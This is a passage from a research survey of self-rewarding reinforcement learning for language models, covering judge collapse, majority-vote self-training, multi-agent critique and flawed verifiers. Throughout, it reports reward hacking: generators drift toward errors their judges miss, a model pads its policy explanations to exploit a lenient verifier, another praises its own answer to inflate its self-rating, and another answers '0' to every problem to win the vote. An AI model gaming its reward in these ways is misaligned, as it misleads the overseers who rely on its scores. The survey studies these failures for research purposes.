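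Before training, the researchers collected pairs of good and bad images for the same prompts. The original judge gave the good image the higher score in 81.2% of pairs. After training with shared weights, this fell to 63.0%. Guessing would give 50%, so the judge lost more than half of its advantage over chance, although training never rewarded it for its verdicts.

However, a shared judge doesn't have to drift in any particular direction. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested whether models come to prefer the kind of text they learn to write, using stories at successive training stages of two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Training made the models' writing more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable stories. It also made the judges more sensitive to length and position. In Meta-Rewarding, the drift toward high scores came more directly from the preference pairs,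 which favoured generous judgments.

### Blind spots that the generator and judge share

The other cause that *Soft-SVeRL* identifies would exist even if the judge never changed. Generator and judge start from the same weights, so the judge may be most overconfident about the responses the generator is most likely to produce. A judge can therefore do well on a fixed test set but poorly on the responses it scores during training. Reinforcement learning makes this mismatch worse by steering the generator toward responses the judge wrongly approves.

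Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, shows how much damage this can do without any drift. Wang trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, using several frozen judges that saw no reference answers. After 150 steps, the results on 200 new problems were as follows:

| Source of the reward | Answers the judge approves | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
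| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Known answers | – | 61% → 65% |

The judge of the same family and size as the generator ended up approving nearly everything, although its weights never changed. The generator's answers had shifted toward errors that the judge misses. The approval rate alone does not distinguish this from always-yes collapse, in which the judge itself changes.

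Choosing a judge from another model family did not reliably protect against this. The Llama judge did worse than the Qwen judge of similar size, probably because it was already worse at telling right answers from wrong ones before training. Even the strongest judge missed some errors. It accepted a solution that correctly worked out that Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

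Image generators behave similarly. With a shared judge, the model's score on GenEval, which tests whether images match their prompts, fell by 9.4 points. When Chen and Pan froze the judge, the score still fell by 7.6, so most of the loss didn't depend on the judge changing. The frozen judge also became less useful as the generator moved away from its starting point. The correlation between its scores and those of three outside image judges dropped from 0.76 to 0.18.

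Mistaken approvals are also the more harmful kind of error. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on arithmetic with artificial errors in the reward. For the same total amount of error, the model ended up less accurate when the errors rewarded wrong answers than when they withheld reward from right ones. Withholding reward weakens the push toward correct answers, while rewarding a wrong answer makes the model more likely to repeat it. In the several self-rewarding methods the team tested, the errors drifted toward rewarding too much.

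### Safeguards for a shared judge

*Soft-SVeRL* adds four safeguards. The simplest is to ask the judge each question several times and count a requirement as met only if at least 75% of the votes are "yes" (three out of three, or at least six out of eight).

Using eight votes instead of three makes the judge more reliable without making it much more lenient toward doubtful cases. Suppose the judge says "yes" to a met requirement 90% of the time, and the votes are independent. The requirement then passes 73% of the time with three votes and 96% of the time with eight. If the judge says "yes" only half the time, it passes about 13% of the time with three votes and 14% with eight. As with DeepSeekMath-V2's repeated analyses, more votes don't help with an error the judge can't detect.

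The next safeguard is to keep training the judge on examples with known labels. Each contains a prompt, a response, one requirement and the correct verdict, and the model earns a reward when its verdict matches. As in GenRM, the model gains nothing by being lenient on these examples. Their labels are the main outside signal that corrects the judge, and the researchers acknowledge that the method depends on having them.

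The labelled examples are a fixed set, so the judge also trains on a replay buffer of the generator's recent responses. The judge's own votes determine the labels in this buffer. A requirement with at least 75% "yes" votes becomes a positive example, one with 37.5% or less becomes a negative example, and the training program ignores those in between.

Replay can make the judge more consistent, but it can't reveal mistakes that the judge makes repeatedly. If the judge approves a failure in seven votes out of eight, the failure enters the buffer as a success. Chen and Pan tested a purer form of this idea by retraining their frozen judge on images that it had labelled itself. Its agreement with the outside judges recovered after each of five rounds, but less each time, with the peak correlation falling from 0.50 to 0.19.

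The last safeguard in *Soft-SVeRL* penalizes "yes" verdicts on responses that failed at least one requirement according to the judge's votes. For every requirement of such a response that received any "yes" votes, training makes "yes" less likely. The penalty reuses verdicts the judge has already written, so it needs no extra judging.

The appendix derives the penalty by asking how a judge should change so that the generator trained against it writes good answers. If that generator is the best possible one for the judge's rewards, under a penalty of strength $\beta$ for leaving a reference model, the gradient with respect to the judge's weights $\phi$ is

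$$\frac1\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{good answers}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated answers}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi\big]\Big).$$

The judge should give higher scores to answers known to be good and lower scores to the generator's answers. The subtracted term, which lowers the scores of the generator's answers, has the opposite sign to the judge term that causes leniency. Applying it to every generated answer would also penalize good ones, so the researchers apply it only to answers that failed.

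The restriction is imprecise. If a response about Paris has three bullet points but uses the word "travel", the restriction also penalises the judge for correctly approving the bullet points. It also cannot fix a complete collapse. Once the judge approves every requirement, no response counts as failed, so the penalty never applies. Replay then adds only positive examples, and only the known labels can still correct the judge.

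The full training objective is

$$\mathcal{J}=\mathcal{J}_{\text{gen}}+\lambda_v\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{ver}}-\lambda_p\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{part}},$$

where $\mathcal{J}_{\text{gen}}$ is the reward for responses, $\mathcal{J}_{\text{ver}}$ the reward for verdicts that match their labels, and $\mathcal{J}_{\text{part}}$ the approval rate that the penalty pushes down. The weights $\lambda_v$ and $\lambda_p$ set the strength of the last two.

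A different remedy is to bring in outside scores during the run. Chen and Pan let their judge change with the generator for 250 steps and then froze it. Freezing alone stopped the judge from drifting and removed 89% of the extra harm from sharing weights, but the GenEval score still fell from 49.5% to 44.9%. When outside judges also scored one image in 16, the score was 54.4%. The full method reached 60.2%, partly by sending the outside judges the images whose scores had risen most suspiciously and partly by judging several noisier versions of every image.

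### How much the safeguards achieved

The researchers compared four versions of *Soft-SVeRL*, each after 100 steps:

| Training for the judge | Votes per question | Penalty weight | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known labels | 3 | 0.5 | 74.77% |
| Known labels | 3 | 0.1 | 75.56% |
| Known labels and replay | 3 | 0.1 | 76.27% |
| Known labels and replay | 8 | 0.1 | 77.02% |

The last version gained about three points over the starting model. A weaker penalty worked better than a strong one, as expected if the penalty also suppresses correct approvals. But each row differs from the previous one by the equivalent of about four prompts out of 541, so the value of each safeguard is uncertain. All four versions include both known labels and a penalty, so the comparison can't show what would happen if either were removed.

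It is also unclear how long the safeguards keep working. The run without them lost 19 points over 400 steps, but the runs with them lasted only 100 steps. These runs show that a shared judge can help at first, but they were too short to show whether it stays accurate over 400 steps. The researchers call for tests with longer training and larger models.

Other judges used in the same study put the three-point gain in perspective:

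| Source of the reward | 100 steps | 200 steps | 400 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, no safeguards | – | – | 55.1% | – |
| The model itself, all safeguards | 77.02% | – | – | – |
| A frozen copy of the starting model | – | 73.83% | – | – |
| GPT-OSS-20B | – | 82.41% | – | 84.20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | – | 84.00% | – | 85.00% |
| Exact rules | – | 87.20% | – | 88.92% |

Judged by the frozen copy, the generator finished at 73.83%, almost the same as its starting score of 73.89%. The copy's judgments were apparently too poor to improve the generator, but they did no measurable harm in 200 steps. This makes it more likely that the changing weights caused the collapse in the unprotected run, although that run was twice as long.

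The protected model did better than the frozen copy in half as many steps, but that doesn't show that sharing weights helped. The protected model also had labelled examples for learning to judge and up to eight votes per question, while the frozen copy had neither. A fairer test would train the frozen judge on the same labels, give it the same number of votes, and compare the two generators.

External judges led to much larger gains than self-judging. The runs had different numbers of steps, so the gains can't be compared exactly, and self-judging might have gained more with longer training. Outside help with the checklists also mattered. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the model reached 82.41% after 200 steps with DeepSeek-R1's checklists, but only 75.07% with checklists the starting model had written. The self-judging runs also used R1's checklists.

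The poor result with the frozen copy may not apply to other tasks. *Grad2Reward* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on medical, scientific and research questions. When the model judged its own answers, it did almost as well as it did with judges of up to 30 billion parameters.

### A live judge that stayed accurate

A shared judge can avoid always-yes collapse even without safeguards of this kind. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 medical conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench benchmark. Physicians had written criteria for each conversation, about 11 on average. The current model wrote the responses and judged each response against each criterion separately. It received no labelled examples of judging and no penalty for saying "yes".

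Its agreement with physicians' verdicts didn't decline during more than 1,200 steps of training, and rose as its responses became longer. On the hardest HealthBench questions, with GPT-4.1 as an outside judge, the live judge also led to better results than a frozen copy of the starting model:

| Judge during training | Score on HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.147 |
| Frozen copy of the starting model | 0.446 |
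| The model itself | 0.486 |
| The model itself, with more random sampling of verdicts | 0.500 |

The model was lenient, though. It scored the starting model's responses to these questions at 0.288, about twice the 0.147 that GPT-4.1 gave them. But its leniency didn't grow uncontrollably during training.

The scoring formula may be part of the reason. HealthBench has some criteria that describe mistakes, and a response loses points for meeting them. If $p_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, which can be negative, and $v_i$ is 1 when the judge decides that the response meets it, the reward is

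$$S=\frac{\sum_i p_i\,v_i}{\sum_{i:\,p_i>0}p_i},$$

with values outside the range from 0 to 1 cut off. A judge that says "yes" to everything would therefore confirm every mistake on the list and lower the reward. In the checklists of *Soft-SVeRL*, "yes" always raises it.

Model size may matter too. Qwen3-32B is more than four times as large as Command R7B and was a fairly good judge from the start. The smaller Qwen3-8B was less stable in the same study. When Ye and colleagues trained it on the conversations and 1,000 of GPT-4.1's verdicts, its judging and responses both improved, but the run broke down after about 600 steps because the model began to repeat itself. With the same mixture, Qwen3-32B remained stable but scored lower than without the extra verdicts.

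## Self-reward with no outside signal

In their medical run, Ye and colleagues used criteria that physicians had written, and the original self-rewarding loop began with answers that people had written and ranked. Without such human input, a model's reward depends only on its own judgments of its answers.

### A reward for being sure

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse this case mathematically. They assume that the reward for an answer is the log of the probability that the current model $\pi_t$ gives it:

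$$r_t(x,y)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x).$$

Here an answer gets more reward the more likely the model was to write it, and the model doesn't grade anything in words. In each round, the current model writes $n$ pairs of answers. A variant of DPO then trains the next model on the differences in reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the current model.

The main guarantee is about confidence. After $T$ rounds, the model gives its favourite answer (the one it is most likely to write) a probability above $1-\delta$ on most prompts. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which it doesn't is at most

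$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\Big[(nc)^{-1/2}+(\kappa_0/n)^{1/2}\,q^{\,T-1}\Big],\qquad q=(1+\sqrt{nc})^{-1/2}.$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its favourite on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log probability between the favourite and the runner-up. $\kappa_0$ measures the starting model's uncertainty. It is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability of the favourite, so it is 2 if the favourite always has a 50% chance. It can be very large for long answers. If the model gives each token of a 100-token favourite a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of $0.9^{100}$, and $\kappa_0$ is about 38,000.

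Only the second term in the brackets contains $\kappa_0$, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues see this as the reason self-rewarding works. They prove that a single round can fail, whatever the algorithm, if the starting model's confidence is too low for the number of examples. They argue that repeated rounds remove the effect of a poor start.

The definitions behind this argument weaken it. The constant $c$ covers the starting model as well as the later ones, so $\kappa_0$ can't be larger than $1/c$, and the second term can't be larger than the first. Extra rounds can therefore at most halve the bound. An unsure starting model also affects the first term, through $c$, no matter how many rounds follow.

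A bigger problem for training better models is that the guarantee doesn't involve correctness. A model that is certain of a wrong answer to every question would meet it perfectly, even though Fu and colleagues call the response the model most favours the "optimal response". They acknowledge that the early rounds are not aimed at an external preference. The theory also describes a different reward from the one in the original loop, where the model graded answers in words against a rubric.

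An example with two possible answers, A and B, makes the effect of this reward clearer. If the penalty has strength $\beta$, the best next model is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1$, each round squares the odds of A against B. A model that starts by answering A 60% of the time will do so 69% of the time after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three, whether A is right or wrong.

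Suppose the model faces 100 such questions, with a 60% favourite on each, and the favourite is right on 70 of them. Its average accuracy at the start is $0.7\times60\%+0.3\times40\%=54\%$. Training it to always give its favourite raises this to 70% without adding any information, but on the other 30 questions its accuracy falls from 40% to zero. If the favourite had been right on only 30 questions, average accuracy would have fallen from 46% to 30%.

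### Majority vote as the answer key

The model in this example could also reach 70% without training, by answering each question many times and taking the most common answer. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the most common answer to set a reward. Their model attempts each mathematics problem 32 times, and the most common final answer replaces the known correct answer. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. The most common answers are recomputed at every step, so the answer key changes as the model does.

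They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on other competition problems. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. With two of the training sets, MATH and old AIME problems, its peak accuracy essentially matched that of a model trained with the true answers.

The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 problems, mostly from a competition training site. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as with true answers, peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the final performance of ordinary training, and then collapsed. Training with true answers kept improving the model slowly past that point. At 16 problems a step, the decline began before the model had seen the whole set once, so repeated problems can't be the cause. On MATH, the collapse came later, after more than two passes through the data.

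During the collapse, the self-assigned reward suddenly jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem. If $p_a$ is the share of attempts that end in answer $a$, the average reward for a problem is

$$\max_a p_a,$$

which equals 1 whenever all the attempts agree. A model that solves every problem and a model that always answers "0" get the same reward.

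A stock answer probably spreads because votes on hard problems are scattered. If 32 attempts produce 25 different answers, four attempts that answer "0" may be enough to win. The habit of answering "0" can earn reward on every problem, whereas the true answer changes from one problem to the next. Once all attempts agree, only the weak penalty for moving away from the starting model discourages the habit.

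*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an odder example, from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 training steps on science questions. When asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for a wheel's top speed and again answered 0. The model could evidently still do the science, but it had learned to make its final answers match each other, and both attempts got full reward because the vote counted only those answers.

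More votes would not solve this because, as Tan and colleagues explain, the errors in a self-generated reward are tied to the model's own predictions. A model that is confidently wrong therefore rewards its mistake and becomes more confident.

Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training before the collapse, and they suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when. That would work, but it brings back an outside signal. The model's own reward doesn't indicate when to stop, because it rises during the collapse.

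Researchers still disagree about when training without labels works, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026). The paper cites work in which gains came from spurious rewards or from test problems that had leaked into the training data, so some of the early improvement may have little to do with the vote. It also cites evidence that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what a model already does, as in the two-answer example.

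A model can also write the problems it trains on. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models that do this with mathematics questions. Invalid questions became more common each round, and filtering by whether the model's answers agreed further raised their share of the training data. The model also kept writing new versions of old questions. Part of the remedy was to have a frozen copy of the base model compare pairs of questions for novelty. The copy has no knowledge that the base model lacked, but its standard for novelty stays fixed.

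### Judges with a reason to object

A vote needs answers that can match exactly. For other tasks, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CoMAS*, tried to get a reward from argument. They trained several copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each with its own weights, on mathematics, coding and science problems without using the known answers. The copies, which they call agents, take three roles at random. One writes a solution, one lists its errors, and one reads both and gives a score $s$ from 1 to 3. A 3 means that the solution is correct and the criticism is mistaken, and a 1 means that the criticism has found a fatal error. The rewards are

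$$r_{\text{solution}}=\frac{s-1}{2},\qquad r_{\text{criticism}}=\frac{3-s}{2}.$$

The critic loses whatever reward the solver gains. The scorer's reward does not depend on the result, and the scorer is penalised only for replies in the wrong format.

The researchers then removed one part at a time. When they removed the scoring step, critics judged solutions directly. The solver's reward was the share of critics who supported its solution, and critics earned rewards for agreeing with each other. Approving everything was the easiest way to earn both rewards, and the agents did so. The average reward rose from about 0.8 towards 1, as in always-yes collapse.

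Removing the critics but keeping the scores had the opposite effect. The agents scored solutions directly and became increasingly strict, so the reward fell. Xue and colleagues hadn't expected this. Nothing in that version rewarded strictness or leniency, so the judging standard could drift.

These are average scores over seven benchmarks:

| | One attempt | Vote over several attempts |
|---|---|---|
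| Before training | 54.2% | 56.9% |
| Full CoMAS, four agents | 55.7% | 58.9% |
| Full CoMAS, two agents | 54.5% | 57.8% |
| Without scoring | 54.1% | 56.6% |
| Without criticism | 53.4% | 56.2% |

Both reduced versions ended slightly below the untrained model. Xue and colleagues compare them with the four-agent system, but describe them as using two agents. With two agents, the full method beats them by only 0.4 to 1.6 points. The reward curves are therefore better evidence of the reduced versions' failure than the benchmark scores are.

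The two rewards for each solution always add up to 1, so their average is 0.5 however good or bad the solutions are. This explains why the full system's reward stayed near 0.5 throughout training, which Xue and colleagues instead take as a sign that training was stable.

A check against known answers is more informative. After 30 steps, 45.8% of all solutions to validation problems were correct, compared with 50.1% of those that the agents' reward counted as correct. If both figures cover the same solutions, the reward was only about four percentage points better than picking solutions at random, up from about one point at the start. The opposed roles seem to have kept this weak signal from disappearing.

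### Sixty runs from the same starting point

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, October 2026) used self-reward without assuming that a correct answer exists. Zhong describes the work as mostly a toy project and not a thorough investigation. It used Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, and 2,400 prompts, mostly about the model itself, such as whether it has feelings, what it thinks of AI risk, and how it would resolve a moral dilemma.

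The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. After each answer, a follow-up prompt asked the model for a reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria. GRPO trained the model on that number for 600 steps. In 30 runs, the follow-up only asked what reward the model would give its response. In another 30, the follow-up also told the model that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. The rating reply earned reward only for containing a valid number, so training never directly rewarded high self-ratings.

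All 60 runs began with the same weights and used the same prompts in the same order, but they produced very different models. Some claimed human-like feelings. Others wrote about bliss or their love of the universe, wrote as loyal members of the Party, or produced nonsensical strings of hyphenated words. The starting model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, but the trained models gave names ranging from Llama-3, another company's model, to the Guardian Angel of China.

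One model learned to praise its answer inside the answer, calling it "a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10". The model sees its answer again when it chooses the rating, so the praise may influence the rating. It could influence a separate judge too. But this model used the same weights to write and to judge, so each update that made it more likely to write the praise also changed how the praise affected its rating.

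Chance probably explains much of the variety. The model already rated its own answers generously before training. It gave a single number in 71 of 248 grading replies, and 42 of those numbers were 9s. With so many high ratings, only one or two ratings in a group of 16 may differ from the rest, and GRPO magnifies small differences. An accidental low rating can then push the model from one style towards another, and the changed model rates the next batch. In the two-answer example, a model that starts near 50% could also end up certain of either answer, depending on which one its first samples happened to favour.

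Zhong didn't test most of the design choices separately, so it isn't clear how much the variety depends on the prompts, the small model or the missing criteria. The untrained model denied having feelings or being conscious every time, while many trained versions said they had feelings. Those claims need particular care because many trained versions also answered "Yes" to almost any question. Zhong therefore also reported the results without the models that said yes too often. Zhong thinks a model of this size is probably not a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter morally.

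Most of the trained models nevertheless gave compatible answers to different questions. Fu and colleagues' theory doesn't cover ratings in words, but it also predicts that a model will become self-consistent. It doesn't predict which view the model will settle on, and in Zhong's runs the same starting weights led to dozens of different views.

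## Self-judging compared with a separate judge

Earlier comparisons of self-judging with a separate judge had mixed results. URPO's generator did slightly better than one trained against a separate reward model, while in *Soft-SVeRL* external judges led to much larger gains than self-judging. These results are hard to reconcile because a separate judge usually differs from the generator in several ways at once. It has its own weights, and it may also be larger, be better trained, or stay frozen while the generator changes. Newer experiments isolate some of these differences.

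### How much a judge adds

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 open language models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, check their own solutions, solutions from other models in the same family, and solutions from other families. The nine tasks included school mathematics, AIME problems, Sudoku, matrix multiplication and science questions. The models didn't train on any of this. Each model wrote solutions and then, given a problem and a solution, reasoned about the solution before answering "correct" or "incorrect".

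The researchers measured what a judge contributes with a quantity they call verifier gain. They imagine a generator that keeps trying until the judge accepts a solution, and compare the share of accepted solutions that are right (the judge's precision) with the generator's accuracy on its own. If the generator is right with probability $a$, and the judge accepts a share $t$ of right solutions and a share $f$ of wrong ones, then

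$$\text{gain}=\frac{a\,t}{a\,t+(1-a)\,f}-a.$$

A more accurate judge can have a smaller gain. Suppose 90% of the generator's solutions are correct. A judge that accepts all of them is 90% accurate, but its gain is zero. A judge that accepts 80% of the correct solutions and 10% of the wrong ones is only 81% accurate, but 98.6% of the solutions it accepts are correct, a gain of 8.6 points.

The formula ignores differences between problems. If the generator can't solve a problem at all, further attempts only give the judge more chances to accept a wrong answer, so the real improvement can be smaller than predicted. The measure still ranks judges well. When Lu and colleagues let 12 models retry up to ten times with each of the 12 as the judge, generator-judge pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more.

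### Similar models miss the same errors

Models gained least from checking their own solutions, slightly more from checks by models in the same family, and most from checks by models in other families. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from checking themselves. They accepted wrong solutions from their own family, including their own, more often than weaker models did, and wrong solutions from other families less often.

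To see whether similarity explains this, Lu and colleagues converted solutions into numerical vectors and measured how similar each pair of models' solutions were. Among the 108 pairs from different families, judges accepted more wrong answers and produced smaller gains when the generator's solutions were more like their own. Within families, judges also accepted more wrong answers from more similar generators, but the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

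A frozen copy of the generator is therefore a separate judge but not an independent one. This fits the earlier experiment, in which a frozen Qwen judge eventually approved 99% of the answers from a Qwen generator of the same size. However, a weak judge from another family also did badly in that experiment.

Another possible explanation for the low gains from self-checking, besides bias towards familiar reasoning, is that some models have already removed the mistakes they can recognise by the time they finish a solution. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models, which gained almost nothing, already recheck their work while solving. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which did gain something.

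Strong models also have less room to gain. A generator that is right 90% of the time can gain at most ten points, while the same model judging other families will mostly see weaker generators with more mistakes to catch. This may exaggerate the contrast for the best models, but it can't easily explain why cross-family checking does best on average, since weak models judge stronger ones too. However, the study may understate the value of an unrelated judge, because it counts its DeepSeek models as a different family from Qwen even though they are Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned.

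Gains also varied by task, and were larger in mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than in questions that require recalling facts. A person can check a completed Sudoku without being able to solve it, but a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't tell whether someone else's answer is correct.

### When freezing the verifier helps and when it hurts

Lu and colleagues only filtered finished solutions. Two studies from 2026 used a verifier during training and reached opposite results about freezing it.

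Wu and Raghunathan (2026) report the favourable result in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, using Qwen3-8B on hard mathematics problems. They first trained a verifier to explain what is wrong with a solution. A reference solution makes flaws easier to find, as with GenRM's example checks, so they showed it to one copy of the model and trained a second copy, which didn't see it, to produce the same verdicts and feedback. They also rewarded the second copy for correct verdicts.

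They then froze this verifier and used it to train a generator. The generator attempts a problem, reads the verifier's feedback, and revises its solution over several rounds. Its reward depends only on whether the final answer matches the known one. The generator had already been through ordinary reinforcement learning until further training didn't help. Training with the verifier brought relative gains of about 33% with feedback and 30% on first attempts without it.

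The researchers also let the generator write its own feedback, which gives a more direct comparison between self-judging and a separate judge:

| Training | First attempt | After 20 rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| With the generator's own feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| With the frozen verifier's feedback | 31.2% | 43.3% |

On first attempts, the generator gained 7.5 points with the separate verifier and 6.1 with self-feedback, so most of the improvement evidently came from practice at revising solutions. The separate verifier had a clearer advantage after 20 rounds, but unlike the self-judging model, it had also learned from reference solutions. The experiment doesn't include a shared model with the same training in verification, so the difference may come from better training rather than separate weights.

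Separating the two roles did let the researchers use a smaller verifier. With the original Qwen3-8B as the generator, final accuracy on the easier half of the problems was 26.4% with a trained 4-billion-parameter verifier, almost the same as the 27.4% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Before training, the smaller verifier was no better than the generator at checking the generator's answers.

The unfavourable result comes from Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*. Their model, Qwen3-4B-Base, trains without any known answers. It attempts each problem many times, and its confidence is the share of attempts that reach the most common answer. That share determines how the program chooses the answer to reward:

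- At 60% or more, the most common answer becomes the label. The same weights also practise verification on this problem, with the label as the correct verdict.
- Between 40% and 60%, the most common answer becomes the label and the model skips verification.
- Below 40%, the model acts as a verifier and checks the five most common answers eight times each. Of the answers that pass more than half their checks, the most common becomes the label. If none passes, the program skips the problem.

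The verifier sees only the problem and a proposed final answer, so a well-written but faulty solution can't influence its judgment. Freezing the verifier at its original weights, instead of updating it during training, lowered accuracy on all five benchmarks. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell from 18.2% to 9.8%, and the chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts fell from 47.0% to 28.8%. These results were only slightly better than the 8.5% and 24.6% scored by a version with no verifier and no bonus for varied solution lengths.

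An outdated verifier does much more damage in the experiment by Li and colleagues than in Wu and Raghunathan's. In Wu and Raghunathan's experiment, the frozen verifier provides only feedback, and the reward depends on the known answer. Bad feedback can waste a round of revision, but it can't earn a wrong answer the full reward. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the verifier helps choose the answer key for the problems the model is least certain about. If it approves a wrong answer, every attempt that reaches that answer is rewarded.

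The verifiers also differed in their training before they were frozen. The first had already learned to find errors, while the second was a base model without instruction training. When the second was allowed to keep training, it learned to make fewer errors and to give more of its verdicts in the required format. Freezing the verifier also meant that the generator no longer practiced judging, because the two roles normally share weights. Earlier experiments suggest that such practice can make a model better at solving problems, so some of the drop may not be due to worse labels.

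Neither study shows that a judge has to share the generator's weights to keep up with it. Showing this would require a comparison with a separate verifier trained on the same new labels as the live one. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* suggests that such a verifier could work well, since its reward model was separate from the generator and led to better results when retrained than when frozen.

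### External judges with known flaws

A generator can also exploit the flaws of a frozen judge. To find out which flaws are dangerous, researchers need to know the true quality of every answer. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) created a task in which a program can compute that quality exactly.

The task is to explain why an access-control policy allows or blocks a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool it uses and the user's role, with 124,416 possible combinations. For any decision, the program can list every smallest set of features that forces it. If a policy blocks all requests that send private data to an outside address, for example, those two features explain the decision to block, and the user's role is irrelevant. The exact score combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) with recall (the share of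 a sufficient set that the explanation cites).

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model against seven kinds of flawed verifier for 150 steps, while the exact one scored every answer without affecting the training. The true score was 0.731 at the start. Where the table gives two figures for the same setting, they come from two runs:

| Verifier | What is wrong with it | True score after training |
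|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Gives full marks if the cited features force the decision, however many irrelevant ones come with them | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Doesn't penalise irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Random errors | Misreads each feature with a probability of 5%, 15% or 30% | 0.821 at 5%; 0.678, 0.648 at 15%; 0.641 at 30% |
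| Outdated policy | Lacks one of the policy's rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse categories | Can't tell some related features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model | Uses a Claude Haiku model to read which features the explanation cites | 0.865 |

The model exploited the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers by citing unnecessary features in its explanations. In the two-feature example, an explanation that cites all ten features would score 1 with the sufficiency verifier but 0.33 with the exact one. During training, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one sufficiency run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. On policies held back from training, the model from the first run scored 0.940 with the sufficiency verifier and 0.667 with the exact one. The explanations didn't get longer, so a limit on length would not have prevented this.

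The outcome-only verifier failed for a different reason. Nearly every explanation already stated the right decision, so all the answers in a group usually got full marks, and the model learned nothing in 137 of 150 steps. Random errors weakened the training signal but gave the model nothing to exploit. At error rates of 15% or more, they did about as much harm as the exploitable flaws, but the verifier's own scores also fell, which would have given a developer some warning.

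The outdated policy and the language model did no measurable harm, and the coarse categories did little harm. These verifiers often gave the wrong score but usually ranked better explanations above worse ones, which is mostly what a GRPO-style update needs. But the language model only had to recognise which features an explanation cited, and the program still decided whether they were the right ones. A judge that had to work out the right reasons itself could do much worse.

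Before training, the researchers tested how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. The outcome-only verifier did so in 50.4% of comparisons, about the same as chance, and the sufficiency verifier did so in 20.8%. Verifiers with similar error rates could still affect training differently. Recall-only scoring and 15% random errors had almost the same rate, at 13.2% and 14.3%, but only recall-only scoring taught the model to pad. Recall-only scoring tends to overrate explanations, while random errors tend to underrate them. For the same amount of misranking, verifiers that overrated answers caused about 2.3 times as much damage.

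That ratio is uncertain. In a second implementation, which included another base model, it was 3.2, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The sufficiency verifier again lowered the true score in all ten runs, clearly in seven, but the losses were smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the first implementation. The same kinds of failure occurred in both, but their severity depended on something Arunkumar and colleagues could not identify.

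Giving the judge separate weights evidently doesn't prevent the answering model from gaming it. But a test of this kind stays valid throughout training if the verifier is frozen, while developers would have to repeat it for a judge that changes during training.

### One model writes the rubric and another gives the score

Developers can also give only part of the judging to a separate model. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write both answers and the rubrics for grading them. A frozen Qwen3-1.7B uses the rubrics to score the answers. The system, called RACE, uses no reference answers or human preferences.

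A model that writes its own rubric could make it so easy that every answer passes. RACE discourages this by rewarding rubrics for telling answers apart. When varied answers to a prompt receive nearly the same score, the program saves the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The model later writes new rubrics for that prompt, and the frozen judge scores the saved pair under each. If the new rubric puts the originally higher-scoring answer ahead by $m$, and the old one put it ahead by $m_{\text{old}}$, the reward for the rubric is

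$$\frac{m}{\max(m_{\text{old}},\,0.05)},$$

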